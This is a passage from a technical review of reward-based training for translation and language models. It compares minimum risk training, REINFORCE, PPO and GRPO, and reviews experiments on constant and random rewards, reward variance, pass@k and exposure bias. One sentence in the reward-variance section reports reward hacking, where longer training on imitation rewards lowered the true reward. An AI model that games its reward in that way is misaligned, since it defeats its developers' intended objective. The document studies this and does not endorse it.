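Shen and colleagues applied minimum risk training to a recurrent network already trained on likelihood. BLEU rose from 29.88 to 31.30 on English–French, from 16.45 to 18.02 on English–German, and by up to 7.2 points on Chinese–English. They suggest the Chinese–English gains may have been larger because those test sets had four references per sentence and because Chinese and English are less alike than the other pairs. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred minimum risk training in 54%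 of cases and likelihood training in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%.

They also tried other scores as the reward. Training on a sentence-level version of TER, the edit-based metric, gave a slightly worse TER than training on BLEU did (53.83 against 53.48, where lower is better) and a slightly lower BLEU than likelihood training did. As with statistical systems, training on a metric did not necessarily give the best score on that metric.

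*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) found that adding the reference to the candidates can destabilize training. Q depends only on how probable the candidates are relative to each other, so the model can improve its objective by making all of them less probable, as long as the reference falls less than its own outputs do. The outputs it generates then get worse. Edunov and colleagues left the reference out. But including it guarantees one candidate with a high reward, which may be why Shen and colleagues considered a random start possible, though much slower.

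### How much of the gain survived on stronger systems

Edunov and colleagues applied minimum risk training to a weak system and to strong ones. Wu and colleagues applied REINFORCE to Transformers, which had just become the standard architecture. Both groups mixed the reward objective with likelihood in their final training.

| System | Task | Likelihood | With reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
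| Small recurrent network, minimum risk | German–English | 23.93 | 26.68 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional network, minimum risk | German–English | 32.23 | 32.84 | 0.61 |
| Convolutional network, minimum risk | English–French | 40.58 | 40.95 | 0.37 |
| Same, with self-attention | English–French | 41.02 | 41.22 | 0.20 |
| Transformer, REINFORCE | English–German | 27.02 | 27.48 | 0.46 |
| Transformer, REINFORCE | English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.63 | 0.51 |
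| Transformer, REINFORCE | Chinese–English | 24.29 | 25.04 | 0.75 |

The two German–English rows give the clearest comparison, because the task and training method are nearly the same and only the starting system is much better. With the better system, the gain from reward training shrank by more than three quarters. The remaining gain was probably real, since repeated runs of the convolutional system differed by only about 0.1 BLEU, but it was small compared with the gains from other methods. Adding untranslated Chinese and English text to ordinary likelihood training raised Wu and colleagues' Chinese–English score by 1.84 points, and reward training on top of that added 0.60.

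Even these gains depended partly on the likelihood term. In a smaller German–English test by Edunov and colleagues, minimum risk training added 0.24 BLEU alone and 0.64 when mixed with the likelihood term. In Wu and colleagues' English–German test, REINFORCE alone added 0.21 BLEU, less than half the gain with the mixture.

The form of the reward objective made less difference. Edunov and colleagues tried four other objectives that used the same BLEU-scored candidates. One, which raised the probability of the best-scoring candidate relative to the rest, reached 32.68 BLEU, against 32.84 for minimum risk training. Generating new candidates during training mattered more. When the researchers generated all candidates once before training, BLEU fell by 0.41, because the model soon learned to tell the old candidates apart and got no feedback on its new mistakes. But generating new candidates at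 every step made training 26 times slower.

Edunov and colleagues got better results generating candidates with beam search, while Wu and colleagues did better with random sampling, by 0.16 to 0.28 BLEU. The difference between the training rules may explain this. The REINFORCE derivation assumes that outputs are drawn in proportion to their probability, which beam search violates. Minimum risk training assigns its own weights to whatever candidates it has.

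### Minimum risk training does not maximize expected reward

The set of samples in minimum risk training is supposed to stand in for all possible translations. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved with a small example that it can lead training to the wrong place. Their model has one parameter θ, between 0 and 0.5, and three possible outputs:

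| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is θ + 0.5 × (1 − θ − 2θ²), which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ². Its slope is 0.5 − 2θ, so it peaks at θ = 0.25 with a value of 0.5625. Raising θ makes the best output, a, more probable, but beyond 0.25 the expected reward falls because the probability of the worthless output b rises faster than that of a.

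Suppose minimum risk training draws two samples at a time with α = 1. At θ = 0.25, the three outputs have probabilities 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625. If training has found the right answer at this θ, the average update should be zero. The table shows the update to θ for each pair that might be drawn. The last column gives the update for α close to zero, divided by α so that it can be compared with the update for α = 1.

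| Sampled pair | Chance | Update, α = 1 | Update, α near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.313 | +0.735 | +0.900 |
| b and c | 0.156 | −0.778 | −1.400 |
| a and b | 0.063 | −0.889 | −1.000 |
| The same output twice | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.053 | 0 |

With α = 1 the average is positive, so θ keeps rising until it settles near 0.295. This happens because probability counts twice, once in sampling and once in Q. Output b rarely appears in a sample, and when it appears with c, Q gives it a weight of only one sixth. The pair that should lower θ the most therefore has too little effect. With α near zero, both outputs in a pair get equal weight, and the error disappears.

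The proof means that minimum risk training lacks REINFORCE's guarantee and is not just a more efficient way to maximize expected reward. The proof doesn't establish how large the error is in practice. At θ = 0.295 the expected reward is 0.5605, only 0.002 below the best possible. Choshen and colleagues point out that a different parametrization could put the two values of θ arbitrarily far apart, but that wouldn't change either expected reward. The example also uses α = 1 and two samples, whereas Shen and colleagues used α = 0.005 and 100 samples. With α = 0.005, the example settles almost exactly at the optimum, θ = 0.25. Real systems had other sources of bias, such as removing duplicates and adding the reference, which the example doesn't measure.

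Kiegeland and Kreutzer reply that the bias has not stopped the method from working. In their tests it did better than every version of REINFORCE, reaching 27.08 BLEU on unfamiliar TED talks against 24.86 for the best alternative. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because it learned from five samples per sentence and REINFORCE learned from one. Choshen and colleagues' more serious challenge is to REINFORCE itself. In their experiments, it improved BLEU nearly as much with a constant reward as with a real one.

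### PPO

OpenAI researchers developed PPO (proximal policy optimization) for simulated robots and video games, where collecting samples takes enough time or computation that it helps to use each batch several times. REINFORCE is not suited to this reuse because it is derived for samples from the current policy, and after one update the samples come from an older one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on the same samples often damage the policy.

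PPO keeps track of the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the sample. For each token it maximizes

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage, meaning the reward minus a baseline, and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. The researchers recommend ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.50 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, PPO stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.60. If its advantage is negative, PPO stops at 0.40. If other updates have moved the probability in the wrong direction, the min leaves the gradient in place so that training can correct it.

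On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. On the first update after sampling, the probability ratio ρ between the current policy and the sampling policy is exactly 1, and the gradient matches that of REINFORCE with a baseline, so clipping matters only when developers reuse samples for further updates.

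PPO's baseline comes from a value model, which predicts at each token the reward still to come. Ranzato and colleagues used a linear predictor for the same purpose, but for language models the value model is usually another network about as large as the policy.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, cites the memory and computation that the value model requires as a reason to drop it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also notes that a reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes each output's advantage from the group alone:

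Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in output i gets this advantage. GRPO puts it into PPO's clipped formula, averages over the tokens of each output and then over the group, and subtracts a KL penalty. If a group for the committee sentence contains the reference wording once, candidate A twice and candidate B once, the rewards are 1, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.28. Their mean is 0.67 and their standard deviation is 0.26, so the advantages are +1.29, +0.12, +0.12 and −1.52. Candidate A, which omits "not", becomes slightly more probable because its reward happens to be above this group's mean.

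| | MIXER | Minimum risk training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Linear predictor | Average reward under Q | Value model | Group mean |
| Advantage differs between tokens | Yes, through the baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Weight of each sample | Equal | Q(y) | Equal | Equal |
| Division by spread of rewards | No | No | Not in the basic formula | Yes |
| Limit on reusing samples | None | None | Clipping | Clipping |

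GRPO is closest to minimum risk training. If α is near zero, the candidates include no duplicates or added reference, and all of them are equally long, the gradient of minimum risk training has the same direction as GRPO's before division by the standard deviation. When lengths differ, the directions differ too, because GRPO averages over the tokens of each output and so gives each token of a long output less weight. Wu and colleagues had already mentioned GRPO's baseline, the mean reward of several samples, as an option in 2018. Each output contributes to the mean it is compared with, so the baseline is not quite independent of the sample, but this does little harm. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that for pass-or-fail rewards, the average update is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, where G is the group size. With eight outputs, the average update is one eighth too small but has the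 right direction.

Clipping came from robotics and had no counterpart in the translation methods. It may matter less in GRPO than its place in the formula suggests. DeepSeekMath's training made only one update after each round of sampling, so ρ was always 1 and clipping never took effect. Developers who reuse samples have since adjusted it. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits the KL penalty and uses "Clip-Higher", a variant with a looser upper limit. Under the usual limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, so the model learns improbable but useful tokens more slowly.

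DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per question and about 144,000 questions, a scale that machine translation had already reached. Shen and colleagues had used up to 100 samples per sentence and training sets of 2.56 to 12 million sentence pairs. GRPO raised DeepSeekMath's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It also beat a method that reinforced all correct answers equally and never penalized wrong ones, which agrees with Kiegeland and Kreutzer's finding that updates away from bad samples help.

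GRPO still usually gives one reward to an entire output, which may be thousands of tokens long. Wu and colleagues had tried giving each word credit for the change in BLEU it caused, but this added only 0.01 to 0.02 points. In DeepSeekMath, scoring each reasoning step separately worked better than giving a single final reward. A reasoning step is perhaps easier to judge by itself than a word in a translation, and separate scores narrow down where a long solution went wrong.

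### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation is the most disputed part of GRPO, and it had a rough precedent in translation. In experiments with the small recurrent network, Edunov and colleagues divided the BLEU scores in each candidate set by the difference between the highest and lowest, so that short sentences, whose scores vary more, would not dominate training.

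If a reward is pass-or-fail and the model solves a prompt with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it means that, with large groups, GRPO follows ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, as *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives. This function increases with p, so the goal for any one prompt is still to succeed every time, but the division changes how much each prompt counts. A small improvement on a prompt the model solves 1% or 99% of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, maximizes the plain success rate.

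*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards because this works as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary little. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that the division does harm when a model has to state the probability of a chance event and its reward depends on the outcome. In that setting the division favors overconfident predictions, and the predictions stayed well calibrated without it.

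With graded rewards such as BLEU, GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a further problem in small groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A narrow win therefore counts as much as a large one. In Choshen and colleagues' example, GRPO with groups of two settles at θ = 0.293, almost the same wrong answer as minimum risk training with α = 1. Without the division, it settles at 0.25. Larger groups reduce the error because their standard deviation varies less from one group to the next, so dividing by it mostly rescales the step.

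## Do the gains come from the reward or from a sharper distribution?

By 2019, reward training typically added about half a BLEU point to a strong translation system. Choshen and colleagues doubted that the reward caused even that gain. Reward training also concentrates a model's probability on the few tokens that were already most likely. They called this effect peakiness, and suspected that it could raise BLEU scores whatever the reward was.

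### Choosing a single token

Choshen and colleagues first reduced the problem to choosing one token. Their simulated model was a single softmax layer over 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a trained Transformer as it translated a standard test set. They gave a reward of 2 for the one token they designated as correct, 1 for any other token among the ten most probable at the start, and 0 for the rest.

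REINFORCE made the correct token the top choice only when that token started in second place. When it started third or fourth, it had still not reached the top after 100,000 updates. When it started lower, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates, roughly the number the researchers estimate for a real system. They used a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value in translation, because smaller rates did not raise the reward. Minimum risk training with 20 samples per update had the same limit, though it increased peakiness only a little.

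The obstacle is sampling, because a token with probability 0.001 comes up only about once in a thousand draws. Meanwhile, the model keeps drawing the most likely tokens, and each draw makes them more probable because they also receive some reward. After 100,000 updates, the distribution's entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, had fallen from about 3 to 0.001, so the model almost always chose the same token. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because its most likely tokens receive half the top reward and it subtracts no baseline that would turn that reward into a penalty.

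Still, real systems often rank the reference's next token low. Choshen and colleagues' German–English system already ranked it first in about two thirds of cases, but in about half of the remaining cases, the token ranked fourth or lower.

### The constant-reward experiment

They then trained this German–English system with REINFORCE. The reward for each token was the expected BLEU score of the full sentence given the tokens so far, which they estimated by sampling completions. Test BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for everything the model produced, BLEU rose to 30.72.

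A constant reward carries no information about translation quality, so the researchers looked for other causes of the gain. The real reward had lowered the average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. After training with it, more reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change at lower ranks, much as the simulation predicted. The constant reward changed the ranks in a similar way. Subtracting a baseline to center the rewards on zero normally speeds up REINFORCE, but here it stopped the system from learning at all. Choshen and colleagues concluded that peakiness, or some other effect unrelated to the reward, might account for part of the gain.

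It is less clear how peakiness would raise BLEU. With greedy search, making the top token more probable doesn't change the translation. With beam search, sharpening can change which partial translations stay in the beam, but a gain of 0.4 points probably also required some tokens to change rank.

### Why a constant reward changes anything

With a constant reward, REINFORCE's expected gradient is zero, but individual updates still change the model. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each of three options, and a softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, REINFORCE raises the sampled option's logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other option's logit by that option's probability. For example, sampling the first option changes the logits by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1.

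| Sampled option | Chance | Probabilities after the update | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.741, 0.184, 0.075 | 0.728 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.322, 0.590, 0.088 | 0.891 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.413, 0.279, 0.308 | 1.084 |
| Average | | 0.582, 0.315, 0.102 | 0.812 |

The average change in each logit is exactly zero, and the average probabilities hardly move. But a model makes only one of the possible updates, and the likeliest one makes its distribution more lopsided. Entropy therefore falls on average, from 0.898 to 0.812. The next sample comes from the changed distribution, so later updates don't simply undo the first. In Choshen and colleagues' simulation, one step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

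Random drift doesn't always sharpen the distribution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, analyzed the case of two options and random rewards. For small steps, average entropy falls if the more likely option's probability is below about 0.82 and rises if it is above.

Sharpening alone doesn't make the model more accurate either. If the first option in the example is correct, its average probability falls from 0.600 to 0.582, and the second option has a 30% chance of overtaking it. If a constant reward improves a real system, the improvement presumably comes from something the example leaves out, such as parameters shared across sentences.

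### Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply

Kiegeland and Kreutzer suspected that the models in earlier tests had little left to learn from the reward. They therefore ran tests on TED talks, with BLEU as the reward, comparing a system that had already trained on such talks with one that had not. They also varied the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied.

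The table gives BLEU with a beam of 5, and in brackets the relative rise in the average probability of the top token.

| Training | Already trained on TED talks | New to TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 (+1%) | 20.35 (+115%) |
| REINFORCE | 34.24 (+25%) | 22.62 (+89%) |
| REINFORCE, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 (+17%) | 21.58 (+79%) |
| REINFORCE, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 (+30%) | 23.82 (+95%) |
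| REINFORCE, baseline | 34.40 (+28%) | 24.53 (+95%) |
| REINFORCE, baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 (+30%) | 24.86 (+95%) |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 (+33%) | 27.08 (+104%) |

Increasing peakiness is not enough to improve BLEU. On unfamiliar text, informative rewards added up to 4.5 BLEU with REINFORCE and 6.7 with minimum risk training. The constant reward increased peakiness more than the informative rewards did, but it made translations worse at the normal learning rate and gained only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. Training the model on its own translations, without a reward, also increased peakiness and didn't help.

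However, the table doesn't separate BLEU gains from peakiness as cleanly as Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest. Every method that improved BLEU also increased peakiness, and on unfamiliar text a lower temperature raised both. The lower temperature may have helped simply because it produced better samples to learn from. Their best evidence that BLEU can rise without added peakiness comes from rescaling the rewards so that some are negative. On unfamiliar text, this scored 0.88 BLEU higher than plain REINFORCE, with slightly less peakiness.

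They also challenged the claim that low-ranked tokens stay low-ranked during training. On familiar text, a higher temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. So did subtracting a baseline from the reward, which lets training lower the probability of the tokens ranked above them.

Most of the disagreement comes from how much each system had left to learn. Choshen and colleagues gave rewards on the same kind of data the system had trained on, and gained 0.4 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained no more than 0.6 when they did the same, and an effect unrelated to the reward could easily be that large. But their constant reward added only 0.01 points in that setting, so they did not reproduce the gain of 0.41. The two studies used different data, learning rates and ways of computing the reward, and neither tested which of these mattered.

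Choshen and colleagues' control is still useful, because without it we can't tell how much of a small gain came from the reward. But the results on unfamiliar text contradict their broader pessimism about reward training. Even on that text, ordinary likelihood training on the reference translations reached 29.38 BLEU, well above the best reward method. Kiegeland and Kreutzer recommend rewards when there are no reference translations but someone can supply a reward.

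### Reward variance

A constant reward is an extreme case of a more common problem, a reward that barely distinguishes between the outputs a model produces. For the committee sentence from earlier, the rewards were 1, 0.70 and 0.28. A different reward model might give 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It ranks the three translations in the same order, so it is just as accurate, but its variance under the policy is 0.00005 instead of 0.062.

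Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance makes training slow, however accurate the rewards are. The minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. For the squeezed rewards in the example, the minimum is about eleven times as long. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel such an even squeeze but also magnify any noise in the rewards.

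They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model's scores as the "true" reward in place of human judgment. They trained five other reward models to imitate it, and made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair of outputs correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly, and all five raised the true reward faster than the sixth.

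In the first epochs, an imitation could work better than the true reward. With longer training, gains from the imitations leveled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall because of reward hacking. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to including a perfectly accurate model designed to train the policy poorly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

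Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model was not the best for another. This may help explain the small gains on familiar text in translation. A peaky system that has already learned its data produces similar samples with similar BLEU scores, so even a good reward provides little training signal.

### Random rewards in language models

The constant-reward experiment wouldn't work with GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If all outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. The closest equivalent is to decide each reward by a coin flip. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The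 random rewards also increased the share of answers in which the model wrote its reasoning as computer code from 65% to over 90%, though it couldn't run the code.

The same treatment often did nothing for models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2. In the BLEUBERI experiments, random rewards had not reliably helped Qwen models either. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder competition. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that some papers underestimated their starting models' scores, which may have inflated reported gains, including these.

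The result matters beyond one experiment because much research depends on this model family. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 46 studies that trained a policy with imperfect rewards, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

### Rival explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can rise. An improbable token can reach its limit, but the limit for a token with probability 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and tokens that were already likely gain on balance. On this account, random rewards reinforced habits that Qwen2.5-Math had learned in pretraining, such as reasoning in code.

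Chen and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Entropy rose in the runs without clipping, so a sharper distribution can't be the whole explanation either. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because the rest of the update averages zero with random rewards, so a small steady bias from clipping could overtake it within a few hundred steps.

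Oertell, Zhan and colleagues report that simpler policy-gradient methods stayed flat under random rewards, while PPO and GRPO could drift far up or down. In a small choice problem without a language model, GRPO favored the options that were more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not. These results fit Kiegeland and Kreutzer's flat results with a constant reward, but they don't explain why GRPO improved without clipping.

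Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* therefore used newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

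Chen and colleagues reply that a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, possibly just as contaminated, gained little, while a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model did improve. But they also report signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base and the stronger model. So their experiment shows that contamination isn't enough to produce the gains, but not that the gains can occur without it.

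Their explanation is that the model is strong. If most of its answers are correct, a coin flip rarely rewards a wrong one. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, rewarding correctness would give the correct answers a combined advantage of 4. If 14 are correct, that advantage would be only 1.75. Random rewards lose all of it on average in both cases, because they give correct answers an average advantage of zero however strong the model is. The calculation therefore explains why strong models suffer less damage, but not why they improve. *Mirage or Method?* also found that the effect depends on how well the model can already solve the task.

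Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of the prompts by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied conversations. The model improved when trained on the mathematics problems, but when trained on the conversations it gained very little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. They attribute this to repeated training on a few similar prompts strengthening whatever the model already tends to do on those prompts, while rewarding arbitrary responses to a wide range of prompts spreads its probability over more responses.

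The other model they tested, OLMo 3, complicates this. After random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its entropy fell slightly, as they expected, but its accuracy on grade-school problems dropped from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on general knowledge and on following instructions fell by only two or three points. Under both Chen and colleagues' account and the idea that sharpening strengthens correct habits, a model that starts at 86% should be especially likely to improve, but high initial accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee a gain.

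### The same random rewards for different models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations with two saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published many stages of its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more carefully selected data. Both learned from the same outputs with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

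| Source of the outputs | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later version | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The later version gained more even when the outputs and rewards were identical, so the number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward can't fully explain the difference. Memorized test answers can't fully explain it either, because the problems were new.

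In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. Neither version gave the model a problem to solve, so training seems to have strengthened a general way of responding to math prompts. They acknowledge that this may be fairly superficial.

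Results varied widely around these averages. When the later version trained on outputs it generated during training, its average gain was 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs produced nearly all of it. At other points in the same phase of training, the average effect ranged from a gain of 26.8 points to a loss of 11.8. This looks like random drift in a model whose score can rise or fall sharply after a small change in its behavior. Choosing the best run afterwards also uses the correct answers, even though training did not.

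Correct rewards were far more dependable than random ones. The version of the model from the end of pretraining solved 2.5% of the problems before training with rewards. Random rewards raised that by an average of 4.3 points, and correct rewards raised it by 79.5. As in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's tests on unfamiliar text, the reward clearly mattered when the model had much to learn and could sometimes produce a good answer.

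### New abilities or likelier answers?

Even a correct reward may only make the model more likely to produce answers it could already give. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 5%. Its average pass@1 is 27.5% and average pass@64 is about 98%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, both averages become 50%, so pass@1 rises and pass@64 falls.

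In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported such a pattern for RLVR. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their starting models caught up as the number of attempts grew. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems where the model sometimes gives the right answer but more often gives a wrong one. Training helps when the most common answer is correct, but otherwise it can remove the right answer altogether. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RLVR changes the final output distribution but not how the model represents arithmetic errors internally.

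But training with rewards can do more than sharpen a model's output distribution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a trained model with its starting model on AIME problems. The trained model's answers were less varied, with 3.2 different openings per 16 answers instead of 15.6, and it wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer instead of 0.3. However, sharpening the starting model's distribution through sampling alone did not consistently reproduce the improvement from training. Replacing a small fraction of the starting model's token choices with the trained model's recovered most of the improvement and kept the answers more varied.

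This resembles what Choshen and colleagues saw in translation, where training also changed the top choice in only a few places. It is more encouraging, though, because a few different choices in a long solution can decide whether the final answer is right.

Other experiments found gains with many attempts as well. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's, while training on easier ones could lower it. The earlier losses may have come largely from continuing to train on problems the model could already solve. But the starting model may still be able to solve a problem it failed 256 times. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on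 average, 256 attempts will all fail about 60% of the time.

The effect of RLVR also depends on the training that comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reward training mostly sharpened the distributions of models that had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions. Models that went straight from pretraining to reward training improved on both pass@1 and pass@32, perhaps because they still had solutions to discover. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

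Clay and colleagues measured how often a model must already produce a behavior for rewards to reinforce it. They rewarded models only for producing a particular movie quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced it learned nothing. The first result is much better than Choshen and colleagues' simulation would suggest, probably because no other output earned a reward.

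Partial credit made rare behaviors easier to learn. On a single AIME problem, a model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when it was rewarded only for the right answer, and to 92.2% when it was also rewarded for each correct step. Clay and colleagues see this as evidence that rewards can teach behavior a model almost never shows. But they built the step rewards from the problem's known solution, so the rewards supplied much of what the model learned, and a behavior that succeeds 3.9% of the time is not that rare. After they trained the model to avoid the right answer, which brought its success rate to zero, the model relearned some of the steps with partial credit but never reached the answer.

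## The dispute over exposure bias

Reward training scores whole outputs, and it takes those outputs from the model itself instead of from human text. Because it makes both changes at once, even a real gain may not come from the reward. Ranzato and colleagues expected some of the gain to come from removing exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use, but it is unclear how much harm this mismatch does.

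### The compounding argument

Ranzato and colleagues warned that when a model predicts each word from its own earlier output, errors "will quickly accumulate". This looks alarming for long outputs. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of no errors is 0.99²⁵, or 78%, for a 25-token sentence, but only about 1 in 23,000 for a 1,000-token output.

This calculation would hold even without exposure bias. If errors never affected later tokens, a 1% chance of error at each token would produce about ten errors in a 1,000-token output, which may be tolerable. Exposure bias adds the claim that one error makes the next more likely, because the model then has to continue a kind of text it never saw in training. In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first error, and about 900 of the 1,000 tokens are affected on average.

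Allowing for recovery changes the result. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.2 at each token. The share of tokens off track then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2), or just under 5%. If the chance of recovery is only 0.01, the share levels off at one half. The size of the problem therefore depends on how well models recover, which has to be measured.

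### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Ranzato and colleagues tested under the name data as demonstrator, was meant to teach models to recover from their own mistakes. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) gave the model the reference's previous word with probability ε at each training token, and its own prediction otherwise. They started with ε at 1 and lowered it during training.

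In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues used it in the system that won a major captioning competition in 2015. A model that always received its own words during training reached only 11.2. Inserting random words from the vocabulary into the prefixes gave 29.2, so a small part of the gain came from noise alone. Scheduled sampling also improved sentence parsing, but the researchers could not tell whether it helped by reducing the mismatch between training and generation or just by reducing overfitting to a training set of 40,000 sentences.

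Scheduled sampling has the weakness shown in the earlier example about a long walk, because its target is always the reference's next word. Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this makes the objective inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data, its best solution is not the true distribution. Suppose half of the training sentences are "good morning" and half are "thank you". If the model always receives its own first word, that word doesn't indicate which sentence the target comes from. After "good", the target is "morning" half the time and "you" the other half. The best solution is therefore to ignore the first word, which makes half of the outputs "good you" or "thank morning". If the model receives its own first word only half the time (ε = 0.5), a quarter of the outputs are mismatched in this way.

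Huszár suspected that the captioning system did well because its training stopped before reaching such a solution. The flaw should also matter less in tasks like parsing, where the input largely determines the right word at each position.

Huszár offered another explanation for strange outputs. Likelihood training penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to something people write, but only lightly for giving some probability to things nobody would write. Sampling can then produce odd text even if wrong prefixes do no harm. Huszár preferred in principle to minimize the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's own outputs and penalizes those that are improbable in human language. He considered this impractical because a finite set of human sentences doesn't give the probability of a new one.

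### Effects on familiar text

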